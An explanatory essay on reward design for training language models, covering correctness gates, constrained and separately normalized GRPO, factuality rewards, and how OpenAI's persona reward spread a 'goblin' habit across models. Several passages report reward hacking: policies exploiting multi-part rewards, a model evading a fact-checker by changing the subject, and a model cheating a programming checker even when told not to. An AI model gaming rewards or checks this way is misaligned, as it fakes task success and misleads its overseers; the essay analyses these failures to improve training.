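A gate gives no guidance when every answer in a group fails, because all the rewards are zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in a model that plans routes for a car. The reward multiplied a driving score by several safety checks, so one violation reduced it to zero. After training, the model scored 0.612 on ordinary scenes, below its starting score of 0.651. Training with three of the checks as separate constraints instead gave a score of 0.774. Driving is very different from writing, but a language model that seldom answers a set of questions correctly would face the same shortage of useful rewards.

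*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training small models on one or a few GPUs, recommends a correctness gate when a policy exploits a reward with several parts. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### A minimum accuracy

A developer can also set a floor for accuracy and ask for the best style above it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[s] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \ge \tau$$

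The usual way to solve this is to train on $s + \lambda c$ and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ as training proceeds. The program raises $\lambda$ while accuracy is below the threshold $\tau$ and lowers it, but never below zero, while accuracy is above $\tau$. The table shows how far each of the four answers is from the group's mean as $\lambda$ grows.

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
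| 0.5 | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.19 | −0.46 |
| 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.46 | +0.06 | −0.59 |
| 1 | +0.19 | +0.59 | −0.06 | −0.71 |
| 2 | +0.69 | +1.09 | −0.56 | −1.21 |

The first row is half the earlier weighted sum, $c + 2s$. If the threshold is 90% and the policy is right half the time, $\lambda$ keeps rising until training favors both right answers over both wrong ones, so the developer doesn't have to guess the weight in advance.

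The threshold replaces the exchange rate with the assumption that accuracy matters only up to 90%. Better style cannot make up for accuracy below that level. Once accuracy exceeds it, $\lambda$ falls toward zero and further gains no longer count. A threshold below the starting accuracy therefore allows accuracy to fall, so a policy that started at 95% could lose five points as its prose improves. The constraint also applies to an average, so the policy can concentrate its errors in one subject, such as medicine, as long as the total stays within the limit.

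Girgis and colleagues tested the idea on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The goal was brevity, and the constraints were correctness and two conditions on the output's format. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | Average length, in tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 127 | 76.8% |
| Constraints, with the total normalized | 120 | 73.1% |
| Constraints, with each score normalized | 257 | 88.7% |

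Without an effective constraint, the model learned to give shorter but less accurate answers. The last two rows use the same constraints and differ only in whether the program normalizes the rewards before or after combining them. An older constrained method that needs a critic got 89.1% with answers of 328 tokens.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Standard GRPO adds up the rewards, then divides by the standard deviation of the total. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is already large, raising it further barely changes the advantages, because the total and its standard deviation increase almost equally. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports this problem in a model that answers questions about images, with a limit on harmful responses. With the total normalized, the multiplier climbed above 3, but 10.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.0% in a run without any limit. With each reward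 normalized separately, the rate was 5.0%. These results come from a single random seed.

GDPO, the method that Liu, Dong and colleagues introduced, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = w_c\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c} + w_s\,\frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

A second step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. It keeps them from growing as the developer adds more rewards.

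Separate normalization preserves differences that standard GRPO loses. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both checks. Standard GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one check or both. GDPO doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 when it passes both. A small style weight $w_s$ also still limits the influence of style when all the answers are right, because $w_s$ no longer cancels.

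Normalizing the rewards separately doesn't settle how much style should count. With equal weights, the four answers get advantages of −0.07, 1.30, 0.50 and −1.73, so training still reinforces C and slightly discourages A. Style scores vary less than correctness scores in this group, so dividing each by its standard deviation makes a point of style count for more. Equal weights here have the same effect as a raw sum with $w = 1.71$. Halving the weight on style gives A an advantage of 0.47 and C one of −0.25. The standard deviations differ from group to group, so the value of a style point relative to a correctness point does too.

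In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO generally beat standard GRPO. For a small model learning to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the model produced no correctly formatted outputs.

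The researchers then combined separate normalization with a gate, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on AIME. Before training, its accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Ungated | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
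| Gated | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gated | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination improved accuracy over the original model, and it still eliminated most of the overlong answers. With the gate in place, changing the weight on length also had the expected effect. This is the best evidence for any of these rules when one reward is much easier to earn than the other, although the easy reward here was a length limit, not a judgment of prose.

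*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards, one for matching people's preferences and one for including what the prompt asked for. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. Verma, however, tried GDPO in four runs and lists it among the ideas that failed. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which is about reasoning over images, points out that normalizing rewards separately and combining them with fixed weights leads to one particular trade-off and can't enforce a minimum for any reward. Enforcing a minimum requires weights that adapt.

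### LongWriter-Zero

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, applied separate normalization to prose. They trained Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of thousands of words with three rewards, and averaged the normalized advantages:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}})$$

The length reward uses a language model to estimate a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay, and texts outside the range score lower. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the writing for qualities such as fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format reward checks the structure and penalizes repetition, because a policy could otherwise reach the required length by repeating nearly the same paragraph. The scores are normalized separately to keep length or format from outweighing writing quality.

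The model's chess-style rating on the team's own set of 100 writing tasks rose from about 200 to over 600. It reached about 1,200 when the model planned before writing, and about 1,400 with extra pretraining on books and reports. All three runs used the same averaging, so comparing them doesn't show how much the normalization contributed.

None of the three rewards checks facts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their writing reward doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy. A fluent report of the right length could therefore score well on all three even if it were full of invented figures.

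### Where there is no checker

All of these rules need a score for correctness. Many conversations, such as one about how to tell a friend you are moving away, have no correct answer to compare with. A developer could leave out the gate for such prompts, but then nothing would check the style reward in the conversations where a warm tone matters most.

A general demand for accuracy can reduce sycophancy but also make models worse at validating users when they deserve it. *FIGS* (2026) gave eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a system prompt that told them to prioritize accuracy. All of them became less sycophantic, but they also failed more often to validate users who deserved it, and 51% of these new failures scored 3 or 4 for severity. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two of them. The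 experiment used prompts, not rewards, so training might have different effects.

Some emotional conversations contain a checkable question. Shi and colleagues took 1,664 benchmark questions and added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after each one, which gave 13,312 test cases. In one example, a student who feels stupid asks for help with a math problem. A program can check the answer while a judge scores the tone, so a gate would work. The researchers used these prompts only for testing, but they recommend that future training reward empathy and correctness together and penalize false agreement.

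### Partly true answers and faulty checkers

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. A developer could reward style only when, say, at least 80% of the claims are true. An answer with 79% true claims then gets no reward, while one with 81% gets the full style reward despite its false claims. Multiplying the style score by the share of true claims avoids this jump but again lets better style make up for lower accuracy. An answer with nine true claims out of ten and a style score of 0.5 gets 0.45, which is less than the 0.48 for an answer with six true claims out of ten and a style score of 0.8.

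*V-Rubrics* (2026) mixes the two approaches for questions about images. A response earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, but a confirmed error from a list of pitfalls cancels that credit and the credit for the final answer. Applied to style, this method would reduce the reward slightly for minor omissions and remove it entirely for a dangerous falsehood. A person or model has to anticipate the dangerous falsehoods for each question.

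The checker also makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Under the plain gate, A earns $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ on average and C earns $0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$, so the polished wrong answer again scores higher. Real checkers can be less reliable than this, as the language models were in Gehrmann's test of summaries. If confident prose is more likely to fool the checker, a style reward that favors it will also make the checker less accurate during training.

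### Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used an automatic fact-checker, VeriScore, as a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The original version took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training, so they built one that took less than five seconds.

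If a reward only checks whether claims are true, a model can score well by saying very little, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty, or by changing the subject. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The full reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{preferred}]$$

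$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports, so the first term is close to the share of claims that are supported. The added 1 also penalizes very short answers, since an answer with a single supported claim scores only 0.5 on this term, while one with twenty claims, all supported, scores 0.95. The second term rewards detail. The last term adds a bonus if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

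The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. In the table, precision is the share of claims that were supported, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
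| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding factual accuracy alone made the answers much more accurate but less helpful. Adding a reward for detail strengthened both effects, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. The preference bonus restored helpfulness and lowered precision by less than two points.

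That bonus is a weighted sum, so a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. If an answer makes 40 claims and 30 are true, its first term is $30/41 \approx 0.73$. With 26 true claims, the term is 0.63, a drop of just under 0.1. Winning the judge's preference therefore makes up for about four extra false claims. In practice, the model didn't exploit this much, since precision hardly fell.

The team also tried DPO, using pairs of answers chosen for their difference in precision. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision but a win rate of only 37.8%. Because the pairs contained no information about helpfulness, the fairer comparison is with the precision-only reward, which had a somewhat higher win rate of 43.5%.

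Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the results, which they say would cost about $4 per answer. Slightly different versions of VeriScore supplied the reward and the final precision scores, so some of the gains may come from adapting to VeriScore's quirks. Llama 3.1 8B judged preference in training, and GPT-4o judged it in the final test. The win rate measures how well an answer follows the user's request, and the study didn't measure whether the prose became more or less natural.

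A checker like VeriScore also can't detect what an answer leaves out. If a drug has five serious side effects and the answer correctly names one, its precision is 100%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, which would be 20% here. Nobody has a complete list of relevant facts for every question, so the method uses a checklist of facts that the original model can already state correctly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a rubric for each question that lists the information a good answer should contain. Either score would penalize an answer that became more pleasant to read by dropping an important warning.

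## How a rewarded verbal habit spreads through a model

A style reward can change text it was never used to score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality led several models to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

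Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports complaints that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

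The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it, since $(66.7/2.5)/(33.3/97.5) \approx 78$.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

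### Finding the reward responsible

A playful prompt will produce some mentions of goblins even if training doesn't encourage them. But the habit seemed to grow with each release, so OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying it.

OpenAI used Codex to compare how reward signals scored training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that contained neither. Holding the task fixed matters because answers about fantasy games would naturally mention goblins and might also score higher for other reasons. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

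This comparison identifies the reward but can't show that the reward favored the words themselves. Suppose outputs with "goblin" score 0.80 on average and the others 0.70. If replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same outputs lowers their average only to 0.78, the word accounts for 0.02 of the gap and the playful writing around it for the other 0.08. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, which would resemble the single-feature comparisons in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Whether the reward favors the word or the playful writing, the policy would learn to write about goblins, because training reinforces every token in a high-scoring response. But if the reward favors whimsy in general, another whimsical habit could develop after goblins are removed.

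Even a small reward preference can make a verbal habit much more frequent. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a factor of about 40. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, a reward difference of 0.37 would shift the optimal policy that far. OpenAI hasn't given the actual values, so this calculation only illustrates the scale.

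### Why the habit appeared under other prompts

OpenAI then tracked how often the creature words appeared over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The same relative growth can produce very different absolute increases. If goblins appear in 1 in 100 responses with the prompt and 1 in 10,000 without it, and both rates quadruple, they reach 4 in 100 and 4 in 10,000. This would happen if training raised the word's log-odds by the same amount everywhere. For a rare word, adding 1.39 to the log-odds multiplies its frequency by $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, whatever the starting frequency. A model uses the same parameters under every prompt, and a reward that never scores ordinary responses does not stop the word from spreading to them.

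The pattern is less even in the released models. In PC Gamer's figures, mentions rose 737% under the "Quirky" personality and 265% under "Friendly", but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". These figures compare whole releases, and people who choose different personalities may ask different questions. They still suggest that a habit spreads more easily to personalities that resemble the one in which the model learned it.

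Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such habits spread. They had Qwen3-4B answer ordinary questions under a prompt that included the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and required a goblin in every answer. They then fine-tuned models on those answers, using a system prompt they chose. The table shows how often these models mentioned goblins, averaged over three such prompts.

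| Training | With the chosen prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Chosen prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the chosen prompt alone kept the habit almost entirely confined to that prompt. When the model had first received goblin training under the default prompt, the same training raised the habit's rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. A model's training history can therefore determine whether a new habit spreads, even if the earlier training taught a different habit. Models that learned sycophancy under another prompt after goblin training under the default prompt also showed sycophancy more evenly across prompts.

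This may explain ChatGPT's habit. If GPT models had already learned some goblin metaphors in their default voice, the Nerdy reward could have strengthened the habit everywhere. But Zhao and colleagues used SFT on small models, and every training example contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward reinforced a word that was initially rare. Even the "confined" habit appeared in one in 250 responses under other prompts, which users of a popular chatbot would probably notice.

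How far a habit spreads also depends on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, using four behaviors, 15 prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their average under the default prompt. The greater this distance, the more the learned behavior stayed confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default, mentions of goblins spread widely to other prompts.

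They also tried making the nerdy voice more like the default one. They used unrelated web text to train the model to answer under the nerdy prompt as it would by default, then taught it about goblins under that prompt. The gap between the goblin rates with and without the prompt shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Most of the gap remained, but the change supports the idea that similarity to the default voice helps a habit spread.

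### When rewarded outputs become training data

OpenAI describes a second route, through the training data for later models. The reward makes mentions of goblins more common in the policy's outputs. Developers reuse some of those outputs as SFT examples, and the next model learns by imitation to mention goblins, including in responses that the Nerdy reward never scores. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

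A simple model shows when this loop makes a habit grow. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the word's frequency by $k$, and a share $p$ of the next model's SFT data comes from the current model. If the rest of the data has no goblins and SFT reproduces the frequency in its data, then

$$f_{\text{next}} = p\,k\,f$$

where $f$ is the frequency at the start of one generation's reinforcement learning and $f_{\text{next}}$ is the frequency at the same point in the next generation. With $k = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, the habit grows by half each generation. With $p = 0.2$, it shrinks by 40%. If developers select outputs for reuse partly by their reward, the habit will grow faster, because the selected examples will contain more goblins than the policy's average output.

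OpenAI's evidence for the loop is that the words appear in the data. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without those examples to see what changed. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its references to goblins could have come from reused outputs, the reward itself, or both.

### How far the remedies go

Retiring the Nerdy personality was quick and removed the setting responsible for two thirds of the mentions. But it did not change the model's parameters, and people who liked the personality could no longer use it.

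OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. In the simple model above, removing the reward sets $k$ to 1. With $p = 0.5$, the habit would then halve each generation, so it could persist for several releases. Filtering removes examples from which the next model would learn the habit, so the two changes are more effective together. But a filter catches only the words on its list, and a blanket ban on "frog" would delete useful answers about frogs. Wu and colleagues also warn that ban lists can change a model's words without changing its judgments. Removing a reward can also strengthen a correlated habit, as in the reward bias substitution cases described earlier.

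None of this could help GPT-5.5, which was already in training. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the request. The instruction works only where it is present, and OpenAI published a command for removing it. Instructions may also override training only partly. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, a prompt telling it to refuse them reduced its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%.

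PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution" and doubts that OpenAI has addressed the root cause. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That description is fair for GPT-5.5 but leaves out the changes to the reward and the training data. It is less clear whether those changes worked, because OpenAI's account gives no goblin rates for a model trained after them.

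According to the post, OpenAI could trace this habit because it was a single, conspicuous noun that anyone could search for. A reward that made a model slightly overconfident, or made it overuse a certain format, could spread in the same way without producing an odd word to search for. The post suggests that such cases are probably much more common than visible ones. That is plausible, but one traced case can't show how common they are.

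### Keeping a style within its prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the spread during training. Their method, persona-preserving regularization, adds a penalty for changing how the model responds under the default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss under the training prompt, $s_0$ is the default prompt, $x$ is the user's message, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\pi$ is the model in training. This KL penalty lets the model change under the training prompt but keeps it close to $\pi_0$ under other prompts, whereas the usual KL penalty limits change under the training prompts themselves.

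The table shows goblin rates after training under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which the habit normally spreads.

| Model | Penalty | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

Mixing the original model's default responses into the training data worked about as well as the penalty and requires no change to the loss. The penalty covers only the default prompt, but it also protected other personas.

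It is less clear that the penalty would work with a style reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose checker the model could cheat. Without the penalty, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A version of the penalty adapted for reinforcement learning cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, including the training prompt, while preserving most of the gain in accuracy. Developers want to prevent cheating under every prompt, but a developer training a personality wants the new voice to appear under the training prompt, where the same penalty might suppress it. The researchers didn't test a style reward.

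### What the account leaves open

OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favored creatures, nor does it describe the judge behind the reward or the criteria that judge applied. The judge may have treated creature metaphors as evidence of playfulness. The prompt also asked the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, and mentioning goblins arguably fits that request. But this wouldn't explain why goblins and gremlins did so much better than dragons or wizards.

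The origin of the first goblin mentions is also unknown. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes, so the model must have mentioned goblins before the reward favored them, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may predate GPT-5.1. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the Nerdy reward caused the first measured rise, since it found the link to that personality only while investigating GPT-5.4.

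### Checks before release

OpenAI searched for mentions of goblins because an employee happened to notice them. A developer could instead have the old and new models answer the same prompts under every personality, then compare how often each model uses every word and short phrase.

This takes a lot of text because most tics are rare. Suppose a word appears in 1 response per 1,000 from the old model and 2.75 per 1,000 from the new one. If the developer checks only that word, a sample of about 5,000 responses from each model will show a significant rise, by the usual threshold, about half the time. If the developer checks 50,000 words, many will rise by chance, and correcting for that increases the requirement to about 30,000 responses per model. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another, which further reduces false alarms.

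Someone then has to judge whether each word belongs where it appears. Wu and colleagues propose two rates for this:

$$I_p = \frac{\text{responses containing } p}{\text{all responses}} \qquad U_p = \frac{\text{responses with an unwarranted } p}{\text{all responses}}$$

If "frog" and "goblin" each appear in 40 of 10,000 responses, both have an $I_p$ of 0.4%. If the word is needless in 2 of the "frog" responses and 36 of the "goblin" responses, $U_p$ is 0.02% for "frog" and 0.36% for "goblin", so only "goblin" needs attention.

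If a word fails this test, the developer can repeat OpenAI's paired comparison for each reward signal and add the word swap to find out whether the reward favors the word or the writing around it. Tracking how often the word appears with and without each personality prompt during training would reveal transfer before release. Searching outputs for the word before reusing them for SFT would catch the habit before it feeds back into training. The same comparisons work for any feature a program can count, such as lists or stated confidence, but they may miss subtler habits.

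A developer also needs a rule for when to investigate. OpenAI had measured the 175% rise months before it connected the habit to a reward. If every unexplained doubling had triggered an audit, the investigation could have begun with GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the episode led to new tools for auditing its models' behavior.

Wu and colleagues describe several later statements by developers about correcting such habits. In September 2026, OpenAI used side-by-side examples to show how it had addressed stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On its release page for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic responded to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon, and said the model now states its main point earlier. In Wu and colleagues' summary, both companies describe how the text improved but don't trace the old habits to a cause in training.

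The Chinese company Xiaomi published a diagnosis of a different kind of repetition, in which its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model repeated identical tool calls within a single response. On September 25, three days after launch, Xiaomi replaced the model with a corrected version under the same name, so anyone tracking a model's habits has to record the date of each test as well as the model's name.
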